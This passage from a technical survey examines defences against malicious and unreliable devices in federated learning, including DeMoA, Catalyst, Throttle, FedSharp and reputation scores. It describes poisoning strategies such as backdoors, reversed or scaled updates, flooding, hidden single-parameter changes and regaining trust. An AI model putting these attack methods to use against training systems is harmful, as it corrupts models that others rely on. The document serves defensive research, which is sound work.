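Norm bounding improved accuracy under untargeted attacks, but planted errors succeeded almost as often as without any defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found that it protected the model well, but their experiments had far fewer malicious devices and measured only general accuracy. Multi-Krum was one of the best defences against planted errors on photographs, but it protected the digit model's accuracy no better than averaging did. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise, was among the few defences that did reasonably well against both kinds of attack.

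Planted errors are also hard to notice for an operator who watches only the model's accuracy. On photographs, one of the simplest backdoors succeeded 74% of the time on average, while the model's general accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 71.2% without an attack.

Some of the weak results reflect the number of malicious devices. Zhang and colleagues also raised the malicious share from 10% to 48%, or 24 devices out of 50. Accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum but by only about 1% with FLTrust. The drop with Krum is not surprising, because its original proof allows for at most 23 malicious devices out of 50.

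FLTrust doesn't depend on an honest majority, because the server trains on its own small set of trustworthy data and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own. When devices had different data, it was the only defence in the benchmark that kept average accuracy near 80% under untargeted attacks. The next best defence averaged about 66%.

*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, when an operator has no such data, another organisation with suitable data check the updates on the server's behalf. It also adds a correction to the devices' training that keeps honest updates closer together, so that false ones are easier to distinguish. The server must pass each device's update to the other organisation, which conflicts with secure aggregation. The method also works only if that organisation's data resemble the devices' own.

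## Experiments that combine unreliable devices with attackers

Researchers usually test absence and attack separately. They either remove honest devices or make some devices malicious while all the others report. A defence can pass both tests and still fail when the two happen together. Suppose the server takes the median of updates from 25 devices, five of them malicious. The median still works despite the attack if every device reports, and despite 16 absences if nobody attacks. But if 16 honest devices are missing during the attack, the server receives five malicious updates and only four honest ones, so the attacker controls the median.

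Adding random absence to an attack does not necessarily test whether absence makes the attack more effective. *Power to the Clients* (2025) studied malicious devices that override everyone else's contributions, and found that the attack still worked when one or two random devices dropped out of each round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) varied the fraction of devices that the server selected, down to a single device per round, and found almost no change in how well attacks worked. But random selection removes honest and malicious devices at the same rate, so the average Byzantine share stays the same. The main attack in the second paper also reduced models to random guessing under several defences, which left little room for absence to increase the damage.

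### Stored information from absent devices

When a server selects only a few devices per round, malicious ones will sometimes be in the majority by chance. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* describes a method, DeMoA, that prevents this by also counting the devices that the server did not select. It relies on momentum, a running average of a device's gradients over several rounds. A round proceeds as follows:

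1. The server selects each device with probability $p$ and sends the model to those it has selected.
2. Each selected device computes a gradient $g_i$, changes its momentum to $(1-\alpha p)\,m_i + \alpha g_i$, and sends the result to the server. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the new gradient counts.
3. For every other device, the server takes the momentum it has stored and shrinks it to $(1-\alpha p)\,m_i$.
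4. The server applies a robust rule to the momentum of all the devices, fresh and stored, and uses the result to change the model.

Suppose the server selects three of 25 devices, two malicious and one honest. The median of the three fresh values probably comes from a malicious device. DeMoA instead takes the median of 25 values, of which only five come from malicious devices.

Shrinking every device's momentum at the same rate keeps the random selection from adding unnecessary noise. It also makes old information fade. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, a device absent for ten rounds keeps 39% of its stored momentum, and one absent for 50 rounds keeps less than 1%, so it counts almost as if it had reported zero. If most devices were away that long, the median would stay near zero and the model would barely change.

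The experiments used 25 devices, five of them malicious, with five kinds of attack and four robust rules. The server selected each device with 50% probability when training on handwritten digits and 10% when training on photographs. The experiments compared DeMoA with three other methods. Two of these, federated averaging and FedCM, which adds momentum on the devices, applied the same robust rules but only to the selected devices. The third was a version of Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping method adapted to neural networks.

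On photographs, federated averaging and FedCM collapsed during the first epoch (the first pass through the training data). With a selection probability of 10%, malicious devices outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds, so an early collapse was likely. The clipping method remained stable when the devices had similar data, but it was less accurate than DeMoA. When the devices had different data, the clipping method's results varied widely between runs, and it sometimes failed. DeMoA had the highest accuracy in most settings.

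The result on digits is harder to explain. Federated averaging and FedCM also collapsed on digits within four epochs, and the paper attributes this to a round with a malicious majority. At a selection probability of 50%, such a round should occur only about once in 2,200 rounds, so the chance of one within four epochs (120 rounds) is about 5%. Either the runs were unlucky or the robust rules failed at a malicious share below one half.

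DeMoA also beat FedCM in a test with 20 honest devices and no attacker, so the stored information helps with ordinary absence too. But DeMoA performed poorly with some of the robust rules. According to the paper, low participation combined with a 20% Byzantine share exceeded what those rules could tolerate.

The proof does not cover a Byzantine share as high as the one in the experiments. In the simplest case, it requires the share to be below $1/(60c(1-p))$, where $c$ measures the error of the robust rule. The paper calls this condition mild and gives $c = 10$ as an example. With $c = 10$ and $p = 0.1$, the limit is 0.19%, about a hundredth of the share in the experiments. The proof also assumes that every device takes part in the first round.

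Storage limits where an operator could use DeMoA. The server keeps one momentum vector per device, which takes about 4 megabytes for a model with a million parameters. The vectors for 100 hospitals are easy to store, but those for ten million phones take up about 40 terabytes. The server must also recognise each returning device and see its individual momentum, so DeMoA cannot be used with anonymous phones or ordinary secure aggregation.

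In these tests, honest and malicious devices were equally likely to be absent, and every selected device reported. The test would be harder if the attacker's devices were always online while honest phones were online only some of the time. None of the attacks was designed to exploit the stored momentum, and the paper lists designing such attacks as future work.

### Why a late update can look like an attack

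In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as updates arrive, without waiting for slow devices. A slow device may therefore send an update that it computed from an old, or stale, version of the model.

Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1.0, and each device's update is 0.2 times the distance to that value. A slow phone receives the model when the parameter is 0, so its update is +0.2. By the time it sends this, the other devices have moved the parameter slightly too far, to 1.2, so their updates are now −0.04. The slow phone's update has the opposite sign and is five times as large. A malicious device that reversed its update and multiplied it by five would send the same number.

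A filter that compares the two kinds of update directly can therefore reject honest updates. Kardam, an early defence for asynchronous training, judges updates by how quickly gradients normally change as the model's parameters change. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kardam may reject honest gradients along with malicious ones.

*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* presents a system called Catalyst, which compares a late update only with others computed from the same version of the model. If up to $f$ devices may be Byzantine, it works like this:

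1. The server sends the current version to the devices and accepts one update per device for each version.
2. Once it has $2f+1$ updates for the current version, it groups them by direction and keeps the largest group.
3. It shortens the longest updates in this group and averages the group to produce a new version.
4. If an update for a recent older version arrives late, the server stores it and immediately sends that device the newest model.
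5. Before producing the next version, the server groups each late update with the earlier updates for the same old version. If the late update passes, it contributes to the new model, with less weight the older it is.

In the example, the server would compare the slow phone's +0.2 with the updates that other phones computed when the parameter was 0. Those were also about +0.2, so the late update would pass.

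The main experiments had 40 devices, ten of them malicious. They compared Catalyst with Kardam, BASGD and FedAsync, which has no defence. BASGD collects updates in several buffers, averages each buffer and takes the median of the averages. The table gives accuracy after a fixed training time. In the attack, malicious devices multiplied their updates by −10.

| System | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attack |
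|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 62.1% | 10.0% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| Kardam | 92.0% | 36.0% | 64.8% | 10.1% |
| BASGD | 66.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Catalyst | 89.4% | 92.0% | 64.6% | 68.7% |

Catalyst was clearly the best under attack. Kardam did well without attackers but could not withstand them, and some of its runs broke down before the time limit.

Catalyst was more accurate with attackers than without, probably because the two columns used different settings. For the test without attackers, the researchers set $f$ to zero, so the server waited for only two updates per version. With ten attackers it waited for 21, and averaging more updates reduces noise. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't measure the damage from the attack.

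Catalyst also resisted a backdoor in the digit model. The backdoor succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 12.7% for Kardam, 34.4% for BASGD and 98.5% for FedAsync. Catalyst's accuracy on ordinary digits was 97.0%, less than one percentage point below that of a model trained without attackers.

The researchers also measured the value of late updates by adapting FLAME, the defence on which Catalyst builds, to use only the first $2f+1$ updates. This version did worse than Catalyst when $f$ was small compared with the number of devices. In that case the server ignores many honest devices, and the slow ones may have data that the fast ones lack.

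However, these devices were only mildly unreliable. Their computing times followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, so hardly any took more than 1.6 times the average. Computing times varied far more among Meta's phones.

The attackers in these tests also always sent updates. In one experiment with 60 devices, Catalyst remained accurate as the malicious share approached 45%. With 27 malicious devices, the server waits for 55 updates but only 33 devices are honest, so the attackers could have stopped training by sending nothing, as the general limit of $n > 3f$ for asynchronous systems implies.

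### Attackers that report too often

If a server applies every update as soon as it arrives, a fast malicious device can flood it with updates. Otsuka and colleagues designed a method called Throttle to limit this. In each round, a device's first update has a weight of $1/n$, its second $1/q$, its third $1/q^2$, and so on. However many updates a device sends, its total weight stays below

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}$$

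With 25 devices and $q = 26$, the limit is 0.08, so a device that floods the server has at most twice the influence of one that reports once. The server also clips the updates. When every device has reported at least once, the server discards any unfinished work, sends everyone the same model and starts a new round.

A larger $q$ restrains attackers more but wastes more of fast honest devices' work. One term in the proven error bound grows with the square of the number of Byzantine devices and shrinks with $(q-1)^2$, so raising $q$ from 2 to 11 makes that term 100 times smaller.

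Otsuka and colleagues tested Throttle on handwritten digits with 25 devices, five of them malicious. In the flooding attacks, the malicious devices sent between a third and 94% of all updates. Throttle remained accurate, while several earlier methods became much less accurate. Throttle's accuracy fell to about 60% under a standard attack called Empire, compared with 96% for a version of BASGD with momentum. In this attack, malicious devices send updates that oppose the average honest gradient. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum to Throttle would narrow the gap, but they have not tested this. All devices drew on the same data, so the experiments did not test Throttle with heterogeneous devices.

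Throttle can stall if a device fails permanently, because a round ends only when every device has reported. The round then never ends, and the weights of further updates shrink towards zero until the model stops changing. A malicious device could cause the same standstill by not reporting. In a separate test without attackers, one device paused for 100 times its computing time after every gradient, with little effect on progress per computed gradient. That test did not cover permanent failure, since the device always resumed.

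### Noise on the connection

Encrypted connections normally reject altered messages, but some proposed radio systems send the numbers as analogue signals, so the receiver gets a slightly distorted copy. In *FedSharp*, Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this distortion coincides with an attack.

They simulated 100 devices arranged in a ring, without a server. The devices take turns. Each combines the models it has received from devices before it in the ring, trains the result on its own data, and sends its new model to devices further along. Noise therefore accumulates as models pass from device to device. Sinha and colleagues estimate that its variance settles at about

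$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta h}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise on one connection, $\eta$ the learning rate, $h$ the curvature of the error surface and $q$ now the number of received models that each device averages. Training gradually removes old noise, but less effectively as the learning rate falls. With the settings in the experiments, $h = 1$ and one model at a time, noise of 0.01 per connection builds up to about 0.04 early in training and 0.16 by the end. Averaging 33 models lowers the final figure to about 0.03.

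Accumulated noise also gives an attacker an advantage. Basil, an earlier method for rings, has each device test the models it receives and continue with the best one. In what the paper calls a hidden attack, malicious devices send the average of the honest models with a large change to a single parameter. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the false model can perform better in the test than any honest one, and Basil often selected it.

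FedSharp assumes that at most $b$ devices are Byzantine and has each device keep the latest models from the $2b$ devices before it. At least $b$ of these are then honest. When its turn comes, a device takes five steps:

1. It takes the median of the received models and checks how each model differs from it. If one parameter accounts for too much of the difference, the device rejects that model.
2. It tests the remaining models on a small batch of its own data and keeps the best $b$.
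3. It averages them, which reduces the noise.
4. It adds a penalty to its training that favours models whose error changes little when noise alters their parameters. The penalty becomes stronger as the learning rate falls.
5. It trains on its own data, with a second penalty for moving far from the average, and sends the result to the next $2b$ devices.

The check in step 1 compares the largest difference in any parameter with the typical difference. For the digit model, ordinary noise gives a ratio of about 5, while a change to a single parameter can give a ratio of up to 300. FedSharp rejects any ratio above 12.

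With 33 malicious devices, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on digits, and Basil reached 29.4% to 38.1%. These ranges cover the hidden attack and a cruder one in which malicious devices sent random numbers, each tested with similar and with different data across devices. On photographs, FedSharp reached 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil 10.0% to 30.5%. Guessing gives 10%, so even FedSharp's photograph models were poor.

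Noise explains much of Basil's failure. Under the crude attack, Basil rejected every malicious model but still deteriorated, and it deteriorated similarly when there were no malicious devices. The hidden attack better shows the combined effect of noise and attackers, because the noise made those attackers harder to recognise. FedSharp's check reduced their share of the average to about 2%.

The comparison also gave FedSharp more resources. With FedSharp, each device received 66 models and took five training steps per turn, while with Basil it received ten models and took one step. Some of the improvement could come from the extra communication and training. On photographs, when devices held different data, a version of Basil in which devices share 5% of their raw data came within 1.4 points of FedSharp under the hidden attack. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a single run cannot establish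 a difference that small.

The guarantee of $b$ honest models also does not make the median in step 1 safe when all the attackers are next to each other, because they can then supply half of the models that a device receives. The experiments placed the attackers at random. Every device also took its turn in every round, so FedSharp's results cover noisy devices but not devices that miss a turn.

### Scoring devices by their history

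DeMoA stores what each device last sent. Many other defences store a score, often called a reputation, for how well each device has behaved, and give devices with low scores less influence. Scoring works best if bad behaviour continues and the server can recognise it.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) simulated 100 rounds in which 20% of the devices were malicious and began reversing their updates in round 10. By round 30, the malicious devices' scores had fallen from 1.0 to below 0.3, while honest devices' scores stayed above 0.85. Some attackers then regained part of their score by temporarily sending honest updates, though the slow-moving average limited their recovery. Reversed updates are among the easiest to recognise, so a subtler attack might leave a smaller gap between the two groups' scores.

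Scores become less reliable when they also measure the connection. In Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), *FLARE*, a device's score has three parts. One measures whether its updates keep a consistent direction, another whether they are unusual compared with other devices' updates, and the last how regularly it reports:

$$r = \beta p + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{1+v}$$

Here $p$ is the share of recent rounds in which the device took part, $v$ is the variance of its response times and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an honest phone with a poor connection that takes part in 40% of rounds and has a variance of 4 scores 0.3 on this part. A malicious phone that is always online and has a variance of 0.25 scores 0.9. If both score 0.9 on the other two parts and all three count equally, the honest phone's total is 0.7 and the malicious phone's is 0.9.

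This would not necessarily exclude the honest phone. FLARE reduces the influence of devices whose scores fall below a threshold and excludes only those below half that threshold. Devices can also regain their scores, though more slowly than they lose them. But the server is also more likely to select devices with high scores, so a phone with a low score may take part less often, which could lower its score further.

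Younesi and colleagues criticise older defences for permanently excluding honest devices with temporary network trouble while missing attackers who adapt. They illustrate this claim but don't measure it. Their formula reduces the risk of permanent exclusion but still penalises devices with poor connections.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) gives hardware and connections even more importance. It selects devices by a score in which suitable hardware counts for 40%, reputation for 30%, low current load for 20% and a fast connection for 10%. A malicious device with ideal hardware, no other work and an instant connection scores 0.7 even if its reputation is zero. An honest device with a reputation of 0.9 but half the maximum score for everything else scores 0.62, so the server prefers the malicious one. The method also multiplies each update's weight by the device's reputation, so a known attacker would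 have little influence after its selection, but an undetected one would still be selected and keep its influence.

Honest devices can also lose reputation for taking part in the same round as an attacker. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server lowers the reputation of every participant in a round that made the model worse. If one attacker among ten participants causes this, the nine honest devices lose reputation too. They regain it by taking part in successful rounds, but a device that rarely connects has fewer chances to do so.

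A score based only on the content of a device's updates avoids penalising slow connections, but it repeats the mistakes of the filter that judges those updates. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) propose a score that estimates how often a robust filter accepts a device's updates. They warn that attackers who escape detection can gradually accumulate trust. In their experiments, which normally used 20 participants, six of them malicious, the scores closely reflected how often the filter caught attackers and how often it wrongly rejected honest devices. So if a filter accepts a careful attacker's updates in 90% of rounds and those of an honest phone with unusual data in 60%, the attacker gets the better reputation.

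Their method also uses the scores in the filter, giving trusted devices more weight when the server averages similar updates. This makes it harder for repeatedly rejected devices to gain influence, but it could also reinforce an early mistake about an honest device.

The concern that such systems exclude poorly connected honest devices while well-connected attackers keep their standing comes mostly from their scoring formulas. The measurements above show that scores can separate crude attackers from honest devices but also reproduce a filter's errors. They do not show how many honest devices lose influence because of a poor connection during an attack, or how much accuracy the model loses as a result.

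A score that permanently excludes an honest phone also deprives the model of that phone's data. *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) confirmed that, even without attackers, such a loss matters mainly when devices hold different data.

An attacker could also try to cause such losses. In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately making devices drop out lowered accuracy more when the devices held different data, and that losing the devices with the most data from certain classes slowed training.
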